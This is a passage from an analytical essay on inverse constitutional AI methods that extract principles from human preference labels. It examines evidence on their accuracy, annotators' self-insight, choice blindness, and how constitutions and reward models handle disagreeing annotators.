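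The finished constitution has ten principles, five of each kind, although the published list doesn't mark which are which. Some read like a statement of values, such as acting "impartially and without bias" and avoiding false or harmful information. Others concern step-by-step instructions or matching a requested style. For comparison, Bell and colleagues ran ICAI on the same HelpSteer2 choices without the reasons, using the same number of clusters and the same models to write and embed the principles. The ten principles from that run are all about clear, detailed and relevant answers in polite or engaging language.

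Bell and colleagues claim only that the reasons bring a constitution closer to the principles annotators used. They concede that several constitutions may still explain the data equally well, and that the models' biases can affect the result.

### What people thought of the two constitutions

To compare the results, they recruited 101 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site for finding survey participants. Of these, 51 saw both constitutions side by side, in random order, and said which they preferred.

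| Question | GCAI | ICAI | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which do you prefer for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which is better grounded morally? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community accept more easily? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Chance can't explain the first three results. The paper's win rates for the last two, 74% and 71%, leave out ties and so overstate those results. When ties are included, about half of the participants chose GCAI on each of these questions.

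When participants explained their preferences, they mentioned factual accuracy most often (19 of 51 for the personal question). One wrote that GCAI's constitution was the only one to address false or harmful information, and another wrote that ICAI's was more about style. Bell and colleagues report that participants favoured GCAI in all 70 answers where they valued safety, ethics or fairness, although the paper's table lists only 48 mentions of those three themes. In half of the 20 answers favouring ICAI, participants expected it to produce more direct responses, and in five they found the list itself shorter or easier to interpret.

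The other 50 participants each rated six single principles, three from each list, on a five-point scale without seeing a whole constitution, and the large differences disappeared. ICAI's principles averaged 4.57 for personal agreement and GCAI's 4.44. On moral grounding, where GCAI had won by 43 to 2, ICAI averaged 3.96 and GCAI 3.90. ICAI also led on fairness, by 4.33 to 4.08, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for its lead on faithfulness, the paper's term for resistance to being twisted or misused, also just excludes zero, although only one of the seven quality ratings is described in the text as showing a difference.

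Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that ratings of single principles can't show what the whole list leaves out. Hardly anyone objects to "directly answer the user's specific request", and nobody would rate it lower for not mentioning misinformation. Only a reader who sees all ten of ICAI's principles can notice that they never mention harm or bias.

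The ratings of individual principles may also contain a mistake. Two appendix tables list the same scores but attribute six of the 20 principles to different constitutions. If the tables match scores to principles correctly, participants rated "act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards" 3.79 for fairness and "provide detailed informative content about the topic" 4.50. Perhaps they used every scale to express general approval, or perhaps some scores were matched to the wrong principles. With about 15 raters per principle, some odd results are also likely by chance. ICAI stays ahead on fairness whichever table's labels are right, but the lead is weak evidence of which principles are fairer.

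### What the constitutions did to a model

Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, one on each constitution. They followed the two stages of Constitutional AI. The first stage, rewriting answers, used 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the second, comparing answers, used 4,000. GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons, and the researchers trained each copy on those choices with direct preference optimisation.

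The two models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. The GCAI model scored 62.4% and the ICAI model 62.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and they scored 42.3% and 42.7% on BBQ, a test of social bias. Their answers to 100 new prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour differed much more. The researchers read all 200 answers and tagged them by theme.

| Theme of the answer | GCAI model | ICAI model |
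|---|---|---|
| Makes harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Contains false or misleading information | 0% | 7% |
| Is discriminatory | 0% | 6% |

The ICAI model responded to a prompt for a fake news article about Samsung with text about a rumoured waterproof phone, while the GCAI model responded with an objection that such articles are unethical. But both models gave the same objection, word for word, to a prompt for a story to ruin an actress's reputation.

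The gap in harmful suggestions is too large to be explained by chance in which prompts came up, though it rests on one trained model per constitution and on tagging by the team that designed GCAI. The gap also makes sense because ICAI's constitution includes an instruction to answer the user's specific request and nothing about harm, which pushes the model towards answering dangerous requests.

A developer would want to know this before training on an extracted constitution, but it isn't evidence about the HelpSteer2 annotators. They mostly compared answers to ordinary requests, so even if they would have objected strongly to the ICAI model's harmful suggestions, their labels would show little of that.

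### Why approval doesn't show a match

GCAI uses the annotators' reasons and PRISM's value statements, while ICAI uses neither. Separating the effects of these two inputs would take four constitutions (one with neither input, one with each alone, and one with both), and the study compared only the first and last.

| | HelpSteer2 only | HelpSteer2 and PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Model guesses the reasons | ICAI | not tested |
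| Annotators supply the reasons | not tested | GCAI |

The two methods also cluster, summarise and score principles differently, so even the full set of four would need the same procedure throughout.

The PRISM statements may well account for most of the preference. Bell and colleagues counted keywords to see where the survey participants' concerns appeared in the source data. Words about fairness occurred in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM statements. The figures were 2.5% and 10.7% for safety, and 1.8% and 9.1% for ethics. These counts are crude (the word "kind" counts as a reference to tone, even in "what kind of"), but the gaps are large. When participants chose GCAI's constitution for its fairness or safety, they were probably responding mainly to what PRISM participants had written. ICAI had no access to those statements, so the survey can't show whether adding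 written reasons improved on ICAI's guesses.

A constitution made from HelpSteer2 reasons alone might have closely resembled ICAI's. Annotators who compare answers to everyday questions write about helpfulness and clarity, so a faithful list of their reasons could be as dull as the constitution that lost.

The survey participants also weren't the people whose choices and statements went into the constitutions, so they had no special knowledge of why a HelpSteer2 annotator preferred one reply to another. The survey asked them which rules they would like an AI to follow, not why the annotators chose as they did. A participant could approve of "avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" without knowing whether it influenced any label.

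Approval and accuracy can conflict. Survey participants would probably dislike a principle favouring longer responses, even if it described the annotators accurately, and prefer admirable principles with no connection to the data. Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates and say the affected people should discuss and ratify them before anyone trains a model on them. Ratification would make a constitution legitimate as a set of rules for the future, whether or not it described past choices correctly.

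### Checking features against annotators' own explanations

A better test of accuracy compares what an algorithm extracts with reasons written by the same people about the same choices. This is possible with the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators explained 44% of their comparisons, according to the paper that introduced it, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). One annotator preferred a response about child development "for its measured advice" and because it recognised that children develop at their own pace. The preference for measured advice could quite easily become a general principle, but a short constitution would probably leave out the more specific point about children.

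Movva and colleagues used these explanations to check the features that WIMHF had found without them. GPT-5 matched the explanation to at least one of the pair's four most active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. If a third of explanations would match almost any four features, the active ones match about 41% of the rest. Each feature matched between 32 and 866 of the 5,000 explanations.

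Some of the matches are convincing. An annotator who picked a route for a cycling trip wrote that the list format helped her read and understand it, and the most active feature was presenting information as a list. A feature can also describe the text correctly without matching the annotator's reason. Another annotator praised a plot outline for being the most structured, but the most active feature was about time management, apparently because the outline gave each act a length in minutes.

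But GPT-5, which judged the matches, had instructions to ignore direction. The feature "does not discuss AI" counts as a match even when the annotator says she enjoyed the discussion of AI. The 60.4% therefore measures how often the features concern something the annotator mentioned, regardless of whether she liked or disliked it.

Direction matters for the sustainability feature, which counts heavily against a response in Community Alignment as a whole. But one annotator explained that she chose a description of a Barcelona restaurant partly because it mentioned locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. Under these rules, a feature about sustainability would match her explanation, while a principle against mentioning sustainability would contradict it.

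A stricter version of the test would require the direction to agree. The test could also cover ICAI's principles, which Movva and colleagues compared with WIMHF's features only on how well they predicted labels. Bell and colleagues had the data to run a similar test. They could have extracted both constitutions from half of the HelpSteer2 pairs, without adding the PRISM statements, and checked on the other half how often the principles favouring the chosen response matched what the annotator had written. That would have directly measured whether starting from written reasons gives a more accurate constitution than guessing them.

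The comparison would need care, because outside readers don't always agree on whether an explanation fits a person. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to write explanations as particular annotators would, using data from VariErr, in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another and said why. Two raters, who could see the annotator's real explanation, checked the model-written ones on 50 items. They found 45.5% and 46% of the best method's explanations plausible for that annotator. For a model that was only prompted, one rater accepted 27% and the other 45%. Explaining a logical judgement is a different task from explaining a preference, but the result gives little reason to trust a discoverer model that is given only one label.

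### What written reasons cost

Most preference datasets don't include annotators' reasons, partly because reasons take time to collect. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, had 332 people label ten film reviews as positive or negative. Most of them also highlighted the words that supported their label. Labelling and highlighting together took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. At that rate, collecting 4,000 labels with reasons would take as long as collecting 10,000 without them.

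The ratio may be quite different for preference data. Writing a sentence takes longer than highlighting words, but comparing two long responses also takes longer than deciding whether a reviewer liked a film, so giving a reason could add proportionally less time.

A project doesn't need a reason for every label, though. If giving a reason makes a label take 2.5 times as long, asking for one on every fifth pair raises the total labelling time by 30%. Spending the same money on extra labels wouldn't replace the reasons, because when two principles always favour the same response, only a written reason can suggest which one the annotator had in mind. Reasons are probably most useful for pairs where several candidate principles fit the choice.

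Reasons are also less consistent than labels. In the film study, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was close to 1 for participants' labels but around 0.3 for the words they highlighted. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a negative review usually contains more evidence than a reader needs to label it, and two readers can cite different parts. Still, a principle based on one annotator's explanation may not describe another's reasons, even when their labels are identical.

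The method of selecting words also affects which words people give as their reasons. In a study by Sullivan and colleagues, the median participant highlighted 14.2% of the words when participants could drag the cursor across phrases, but 5.7% when they had to click each word separately, although they could still select every word they wanted. They tended to mark whole phrases such as "worst movie I have seen" when dragging, but only "worst movie" when clicking. Rewording the instructions made much less difference.

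Something similar may happen with preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives examples of annotators explaining how they ranked two responses or rated each one separately. When ranking, they mostly described differences, for instance that the losing response was "a bit unnatural". When rating, they mainly described what was good about each response, sometimes only that it had followed the instruction. The examples are few and illustrative, but they suggest that a constitution built from explained rankings would tend to leave out qualities that both responses shared, even if the annotator considered them essential.

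### Could annotators recognise their own constitution?

Neither Bell and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues showed the annotators the result. A recognition test would do this. Each annotator would label enough pairs for researchers to extract a constitution from her choices alone. The researchers would then show her that constitution among several decoys and ask which one describes how she chose.

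The choice of decoys determines what the test can show. One should come from another annotator who labelled the same prompts, so that the annotator being tested can't recognise her own list by its subject, such as recipes. Another should contain different principles from her own list but fit her labels equally well. This addresses the Rashomon problem, because she might be able to choose between the two lists when her labels give no basis for choosing. The last should be an attractive general list that a model wrote without seeing any labels, to detect people who just pick the principles they admire, as the GCAI survey invited its participants to do. All four lists would need to be the same length and style.

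With four lists, guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Among 100 annotators, about 34 correct picks would be enough to rule out guessing at the usual standard. Which decoy people chose by mistake would matter as much as the number of correct picks. If they could tell their own list from another annotator's but not from the equally accurate alternative, the extraction would have captured something about each person without identifying her reasons.

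Researchers should also separately ask the annotator which list of principles she would want an AI to follow. She might recognise "select the longer response" as a fair description of her choices and still not want a model to learn it. Researchers would need to ask about both recognition and approval to find out that the principle is accurate and that she rejects it.

Community Alignment has much of the structure such a study needs. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 of its prompts, which would supply decoys on the same subjects. The median annotator completed only 26 conversations, which is little data for a personal constitution, but some made 200 or more annotations. Researchers would have to reach the annotators soon after the labelling, while they still remembered it, or recruit new ones.

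If annotators couldn't pick out their own constitutions, it would be hard to argue that the constitutions represent what they meant, at least as they understand it. If they could, that would be good evidence that they accept the principles as their reasons, but not proof that the principles produced their choices, because people can be wrong about why they chose something.

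## What studies of human judges found

In the 1950s, psychologists began fitting simple formulas to the judgements of doctors and clinical psychologists. They then asked whether a formula that predicted a clinician's judgements also described how she made them, and whether she could describe her reasoning any better herself. ICAI raises the same two questions about annotators.

### Modelling one judge

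Researchers call the method policy capturing, or judgement analysis. A judge sees many cases, each described by the same pieces of information, called cues, and gives a verdict $J$ on each. A regression then finds the weights $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that best predict her verdicts from the cues:

$$J=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k$$

Suppose a general practitioner says how likely she is, from 0 to 100, to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of four patients. The formula that best fits her answers starts at 8 points and adds 14 if the patient smokes and 54 if the patient has high cholesterol.

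| Patient | GP's rating | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, normal cholesterol | 10 | 8 |
| Smoker, normal cholesterol | 20 | 22 |
| Non-smoker, high cholesterol | 60 | 62 |
| Smoker, high cholesterol | 78 | 76 |

The formula's predictions are never off by more than two points, and it correctly shows that cholesterol matters much more to her than smoking. But smoking raised her rating by 10 points when cholesterol was normal and by 18 when it was high, while the formula adds 14 in both cases. If she believes that each risk makes the other worse, the formula omits that belief even though it predicts her ratings almost perfectly.

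Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, present such models as a way to reveal how much weight doctors give each clinical or social fact. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, gave GPs 12 or 13 cues about each patient and found that only about four influenced the average doctor.

An extracted constitution resembles a captured policy written in words, but it is based on worse data. In policy capturing, researchers choose the cues and show the judge nothing else, so they know everything her verdicts could depend on. An annotator reads free text, and a language model can only infer afterwards which features of the text affected the annotator's choice.

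### Prediction without the process

Even with full control over the cues, a formula can predict a judge without describing her reasoning. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, makes the point with two formulas for combining cues $X$ and $Y$:

$$J=X+Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad J=\sqrt{X^2+2XY+Y^2}$$

For positive numbers, the two always give the same answer. One judge could add the cues and another could calculate the squares and the root, and a researcher couldn't distinguish them by their verdicts. Hoffman concludes that even perfect prediction wouldn't show that a researcher had discovered the judge's mental process.

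Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, so the formula describes both correctly without distinguishing them. Similarly, a paramorphic model can predict a judge's decisions without showing how the judge reached them. Hoffman didn't consider this a defect, since he thought a model that predicted well was an adequate description for scientific purposes. Findeis and colleagues take much the same position about their constitutions.

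In one of Hoffman's examples, a psychologist he calls D rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores and described his method at length. D said he looked for an overall pattern, with at least two of three particular scores high and a fourth average or low. He said other scores mattered only in pairs, when both were extreme. Hoffman turned this description into a model that multiplied the paired scores and gave extreme values extra weight. Its predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the scores.

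Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But by his own argument, the 0.91 can't show that D was just adding up scores, because a judge who looks for patterns can produce nearly the same ratings as one who adds. Multiplying two scores is also only one way to represent what D said about pairs. Hoffman also points out that D was only one person.

An extracted constitution could mislead in the same way. An annotator might prefer shorter answers except when the prompt asks for a full proof. A rule that always favours shorter answers might predict her labels as well as her real rule does, or even better if the judge model is bad at recognising requests for proofs.

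### Why wrong weights can predict well

Simple formulas can predict well even with badly wrong weights. In *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) taught students to price imaginary diamonds rated on cut, colour, clarity and carat. After each guess, the student saw the true price, which a computer calculated from the four ratings plus a little random noise. Carat had the largest weight, twice that of cut and eight times that of colour.

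In the second half of the training, the median correlation between a student's guesses and the true prices was 0.76. Giving all four attributes equal weight would have produced a correlation of 0.73, and using only carat would have produced 0.84.

These attributes were almost uncorrelated. When attributes rise and fall together, as length and detail do in chatbot responses, nearly all sets of weights make similar predictions. John and Edwards make this criticism of an earlier experiment by Schmitt, who had found that people's stated weights predicted as well as fitted weights did. His attributes were so strongly correlated that bad weights would probably have done well too.

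A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an annotator gives accuracy three times the weight of detail, and an extracted constitution has the priorities backwards, with detail at three times the weight of accuracy. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between how much the two responses in a pair differ in accuracy and how much they differ in detail, with both differences measured on the same scale. The correlation between the annotator's score and the constitution's is then

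$$\frac{6+10\rho}{10+6\rho}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation between accuracy and detail | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs on which they choose the same response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 93% |

If accuracy and detail correlate at 0.8, a constitution with exactly the wrong priorities matches 89% of the choices of an annotator who never makes a mistake. In a test on 65 pairs, it would get about seven wrong. Real annotators' mistakes would easily hide that difference.

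### Can judges state their own weights?

Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had mattered, then compared the points with the fitted weights. His results for two people who rated intelligence from nine cues are a reason not to treat good prediction as a sign of self-knowledge. A weighted sum predicted one judge's ratings about as well as the consistency of those ratings allowed, but the judge's stated weights differed greatly from the fitted ones for three of the cues. The formula predicted the other judge's ratings less well, even though that judge's stated weights closely matched the fitted ones.

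Harries reviewed the studies that followed and found that models built from judges' stated weights consistently predicted their judgements less well than models fitted to those judgements. The gap varied a great deal between people, and she describes self-insight on average as moderate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because a regression uses the weights that best fit their judgements, including random errors. A weighted sum based on stated weights can at best tie with it on the same cases.

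Researchers disagree about how to read a moderate result. Harries, Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, point out that the same correlation between stated and fitted weights can count as evidence of insight, because it is above zero, or of poor insight, because it falls short of what is possible. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes such tests as comparing two reconstructions, one from the person's verdicts and one from her description. A mismatch could therefore come from a bad regression as well as from poor self-knowledge.

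After the training, John and Edwards's students ranked the four attributes and said how many times more important one was than another. Overall, prices calculated from these weights came close to prices calculated from the true weights. John and Edwards call this strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes.

But the match with the true weights mainly shows that the students had learned what makes a diamond expensive. A student could know that carat matters most and still give too much weight to colour when pricing a particular stone. Self-knowledge depends on how well the stated weights fit the students' own guesses, and that fit was weaker. In the first of the two experiments, fitted weights correlated with the guesses at a median of 0.80 in the second half of training, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the stated weights. For three of the nine students, the stated weights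 fit the guesses poorly.

The GPs in Harries's thesis agreed with one another more in the policies they stated than in the ones the regressions found, and they tended to overrate certain cues. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports a study in which 30 GPs chose which facts about a patient to look up before deciding. The importance they assigned to each fact resembled how often they looked it up, but not how much it affected their decisions. The doctors may have known which facts they paid attention to, but not which ones influenced them. Harries also found support for another explanation, that the doctors were describing an ideal of good practice.

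Both explanations matter for methods such as GCAI that build constitutions from annotators' written reasons. If annotators report what they noticed, their reasons will include considerations that had no effect on the choice. If they report an ideal, their reasons will be more alike than their choices, and a constitution based on them will exaggerate how much annotators agree.

People might recognise a policy that they can't put into numbers. Reilly and Doherty reported that judges could recognise their own fitted policies. Harries also ran a recognition study, with policies drawn as bar charts, but she rejected the idea that her doctors had insight they couldn't state. A chart with a dozen bars isn't easy to read, so people might do better with a written list, though the test would be meaningful only if the decoys were hard to tell from the real policy.

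### Explaining a choice afterwards

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against self-reports in 1977. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what would plausibly cause it, just as an outside observer would.

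Critics have objected to this on several grounds. A shopper who saw one arrangement of stockings could not have discovered an effect that appears only when researchers compare many shoppers. Her answer that a pair "felt softer" may also have been true but incomplete, if it felt softer to her because she handled it last. Harries summarises a related criticism by the psychologist Peter White, that the researchers and their subjects may have been giving different kinds of description of the same event. Harries adds that a wrong explanation doesn't prove a lack of self-knowledge, and that a right one could be a guess.

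The stockings effect doesn't carry over directly to annotation either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) collected three judgements on each of 1,000 preference pairs, with the responses in random order, and found no bias towards the first or second position. Annotators also compare responses that differ, so their explanations can refer to real differences.

In choice blindness experiments, researchers change a person's choice before asking them to explain it. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, and secretly handed some of them the other face. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Later studies switched people's answers to moral and political questions, and people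 noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

### Choice blindness among annotators

Wu applied the method to preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Ten of these choices were each followed by a new page with one response and a question about why the participant had picked it. On four of the ten pages, the response was the one the participant had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

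In one case, the user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant picked a response about the association with Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second response as specific and accurate, citing its claim about brightness.

Most of the explanations weren't like this, though. Wu used language models to sort them by which response they described, then checked the results by hand.

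| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| Details of the response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped-in response | 21% |
| Only vague praise that would fit either | 35.5% |

When people missed the swap but gave a specific explanation, they described their original choice in 69 cases and the swapped-in response in 42. This suggests that many remembered a real reason, even with the wrong text in front of them. The true gap may be smaller, because a second check covered only the explanations that seemed to describe the swapped-in response, and reclassified 13 of them.

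There are also good reasons not to read the 91% as the share of annotators who don't know what they chose:

- The explanation page showed a single response without its label, so participants had to spot the swap from memory. Both responses answered the same question, and the pairs were often close. Participants' choices matched the dataset's own labels only 56% of the time.
- Silence doesn't always mean that someone noticed nothing. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and paid workers have little reason to argue with the page.
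- Eleven of the 50 participants made all 18 objections. The results therefore depend heavily on who took part, and Wu's margin of about four points either way, which fits 200 independent trials, is probably too narrow.

The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about labels. Wu treats an undetected swap as a corrupted label, but ordinary annotation involves no swaps, and a platform would have recorded the participant's original choice correctly. In a fifth of the swaps, participants gave a specific, sensible reason for a choice they never made, and explanations of undetected swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or writing time. Someone who extracts principles from written reasons can't pick out the invented ones by how they read. Keeping both responses on screen while annotators write, as Wu says professional platforms often do, should make this kind of mistake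 much rarer.

### What annotators read

De Langis and colleagues recorded how their 300 participants read each prompt and its two responses, a method that doesn't depend on participants' memory or honesty. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the cursor over the words to see them, and software logged where the cursor went and for how long.

In 54% of trials, participants returned to a section they had left. They returned to the response they would choose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the response they would reject in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, but participants who made up their minds only while re-reading could have produced the same pattern, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

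Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315, and more often switched back and forth between the two responses. This switching happened in about 18% of trials. It may mean the annotator had no settled criterion for the pair, although a difficult pair could easily cause both the switching and the disagreement.

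De Langis and colleagues also found that people often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. Records of what annotators read can therefore rule out some false explanations that labels alone can't. If an extracted principle attributes a choice to a closing summary that the annotator's cursor never reached, the summary can't have been her reason. A missed paragraph is much better evidence than a missed word, because the software ignored any word the cursor rested on for less than 160 milliseconds. It recorded the average participant on only 55% of the words in the responses.

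However, reading data can't establish why someone made a choice. The GPs looked up facts that had little effect on their decisions, and annotators may linger over a sentence because it is confusing. One participant in the mouse-tracking study spent a long time on an odd claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", then chose the response that contained it. Having to reveal blurred text also slows people down, so they may read less or more carefully than they would in ordinary annotation.

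### Criteria that form during judging

All these methods look for reasons that an annotator had when she chose, but she may not have had any until she started comparing. Wu draws on psychological research holding that people construct many preferences when asked for them, rather than recall them from memory. Wu also cites experiments in which people gave false explanations for choices they hadn't made, and the explanations became partly true afterwards. People who had received a face they hadn't chosen tended to favour it in later choices, and people whose political answers the experimenters had secretly changed went on to shift their voting intentions.

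Annotators can also change their criteria just by seeing more examples. Suppose someone labels 100 pairs in which one response is always more detailed and the other more concise. She picks the detailed response in the first 40, then notices how much of the detail is padding and picks the concise one in the remaining 60. The principle "select the more concise response" reproduces 60 of her labels, so it looks like a weak preference, even though she strongly preferred detail at first and concision later.

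It isn't obvious whether her early or later labels reflect what she meant. The later ones may be better informed, or she may have become tired and wanted less to read. Extracting principles separately from the early and later labels would at least reveal the change. Researchers could then show her some of the early pairs again. If she now picks the concise response and says her first answers were mistakes, they would have good reason to give the later labels more weight. Saravanan and colleagues' proposed method for measuring noise would miss this, because it treats an annotator who contradicts herself as having answered at random.

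Even sincere labels are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a constitution, because one annotator's labels may not all reflect the same intent. The reasons she gives are imperfect too, because she writes them after choosing and they can make the choice look more settled than it was.

Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. That would prevent them from inventing reasons to fit a choice they had already made, but it could also change what they choose. Harries describes a 1991 study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which people who analysed the reasons for their judgements agreed less with experts than people who did not. A project could measure the effect by having a random half of its annotators state criteria first and comparing the two halves' labels on the same pairs. If the labels differed, principles drawn from the first group would describe a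 more deliberate way of judging than the one used for the rest of the dataset.

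## Differences between individuals and groups

Most preference datasets contain labels from many people, and ICAI normally extracts one constitution from all the labels. If the annotators disagree, that constitution can misrepresent some or even all of them.

### One list for people who disagree

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pairs, and the two responses in each pair differ only in length. Sixty annotators always prefer the shorter response and 40 always prefer the longer one. The principle "select the shorter response" reproduces 60% of the labels. No other single constitution can do better, because an executor without information about who is judging has to give the same verdict for every annotator. But if each group has its own constitution, a single principle in each is enough to reproduce every label.

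In the example, the constitution is completely right about 60 people and completely wrong about the other 40. Its score of 60% looks like a weak preference that everyone shares, although nobody has one. If the dataset records who gave each label, researchers can detect this split by calculating a principle's accuracy separately for each annotator.

Combining the labels first makes the problem harder to see. If researchers replace the 100 labels for each pair with the majority label, "select the shorter response" reproduces every majority label, and the constitution looks perfect.

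A pooled constitution can also misdescribe everyone. Suppose three groups of equal size care about length, tone and layout:

| | Length | Tone | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Short | Formal | Prose |
| Group 2 | Short | Casual | Lists |
| Group 3 | Long | Formal | Lists |
| Majority | Short | Formal | Lists |

On pairs that differ in only one of these features, each majority preference matches two-thirds of the labels, so ICAI could well put all three in the constitution. But every group disagrees with one of the three principles, so no annotator wants the short, formal lists that this constitution would favor.

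### A concern that few people have

Suppose 20 of 100 annotators use screen readers and find tables hard to follow. When one response has a table and the other gives the same information in sentences, these 20 always choose the sentences. The other 80 choose the table 60% of the time. Such pairs make up 5% of the dataset.

ICAI removes the principle "select the response without a table" because it applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. A separate constitution for the 20 annotators would also leave it out. The principle matches their choice every time it applies, but it applies to only 5% of their pairs.

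Lowering the cut-off wouldn't be enough either. The principle applies to 5% of pairs and, on the pooled labels, is right only 52% of the time, so it gains about 0.2 net correct votes per hundred pairs, and nearly any other principle would outrank it. ICAI+, the variant from Clifford and colleagues, sets its minimum coverage at only 2% or 4%, but this principle would fail its accuracy test. Researchers could keep the principle only if they both lowered the cut-off and analysed the 20 annotators separately. Even then, ICAI+ might drop it by chance. With the 4% setting, it can drop a principle after about 20 pairs, and there is about a one-in-three chance that this principle wouldn't apply to any of them.

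The pooled accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the 20 annotators' labels on these pairs are only 1% of the total. Researchers are more likely to learn of such a concern by asking people what they want, as Bell and colleagues did when they drew general principles from PRISM participants' statements.

### How reward models combine different people

The same problem affects reward models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions she was following, or a momentary lapse.

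They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

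Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to each of the other responses. With $p(a,b)$ for the share who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $k$ responses in total, it is

$$B(a)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

When the scores fit the labels as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate essentially equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by how often they win.

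This can produce a result that most annotators oppose. Suppose 60 annotators rank a brief answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while 40 rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the brief one last. The table shows how many annotators prefer the response in each row.

| Response | Against brief | Against medium | Against long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
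| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the medium answer the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the brief one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. This outcome isn't obviously bad, since the medium answer is nobody's last choice and the brief one is the last choice of 40 people.

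The proof assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of seeing every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. ICAI instead counts each principle's correct and incorrect votes and keeps the few principles that do best. In the example, "select the shorter response" reproduces 73% of the labels across the three kinds of pair. "Select the response of medium length" applies to two of the three kinds and is right on 70% of those, so ICAI ranks it lower. A constitution containing only the top principle would pick the brief answer, while a reward model trained on the same labels would pick the medium one. So when annotators disagree, a constitution is a less reliable guide to what a reward model will learn from their labels.

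But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a result that does apply to ICAI. No method based only on such comparisons can always rank responses by their average value to people, even with unlimited data. A label records which response someone preferred but not how much the choice mattered to them. If four in five users are well off, a principle against mentioning the Pell Grant could reproduce 80% of the labels on those pairs, which would count as a success under ICAI. A developer could at least read the principle and ask why users seemed to dislike information about financial aid, which is much harder to do with a reward model.

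Researchers may be able to detect hidden context before they extract a constitution. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of scores, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves. On HH-RLHF, the figure was 89% for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels, and only 53% for the two combined. Such a drop would be a good reason not to summarise the combined labels in one constitution.

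### ICAI's constitutions for two users and two groups

Findeis and colleagues chose two Chatbot Arena users, one with nine labels and one with 12, because their preferences differed. They generated a constitution for each user, changing the prompts to get more specific principles and to make the judge model follow them more closely. Each constitution improved the judge's agreement with its own user's labels but transferred poorly to the other user's.

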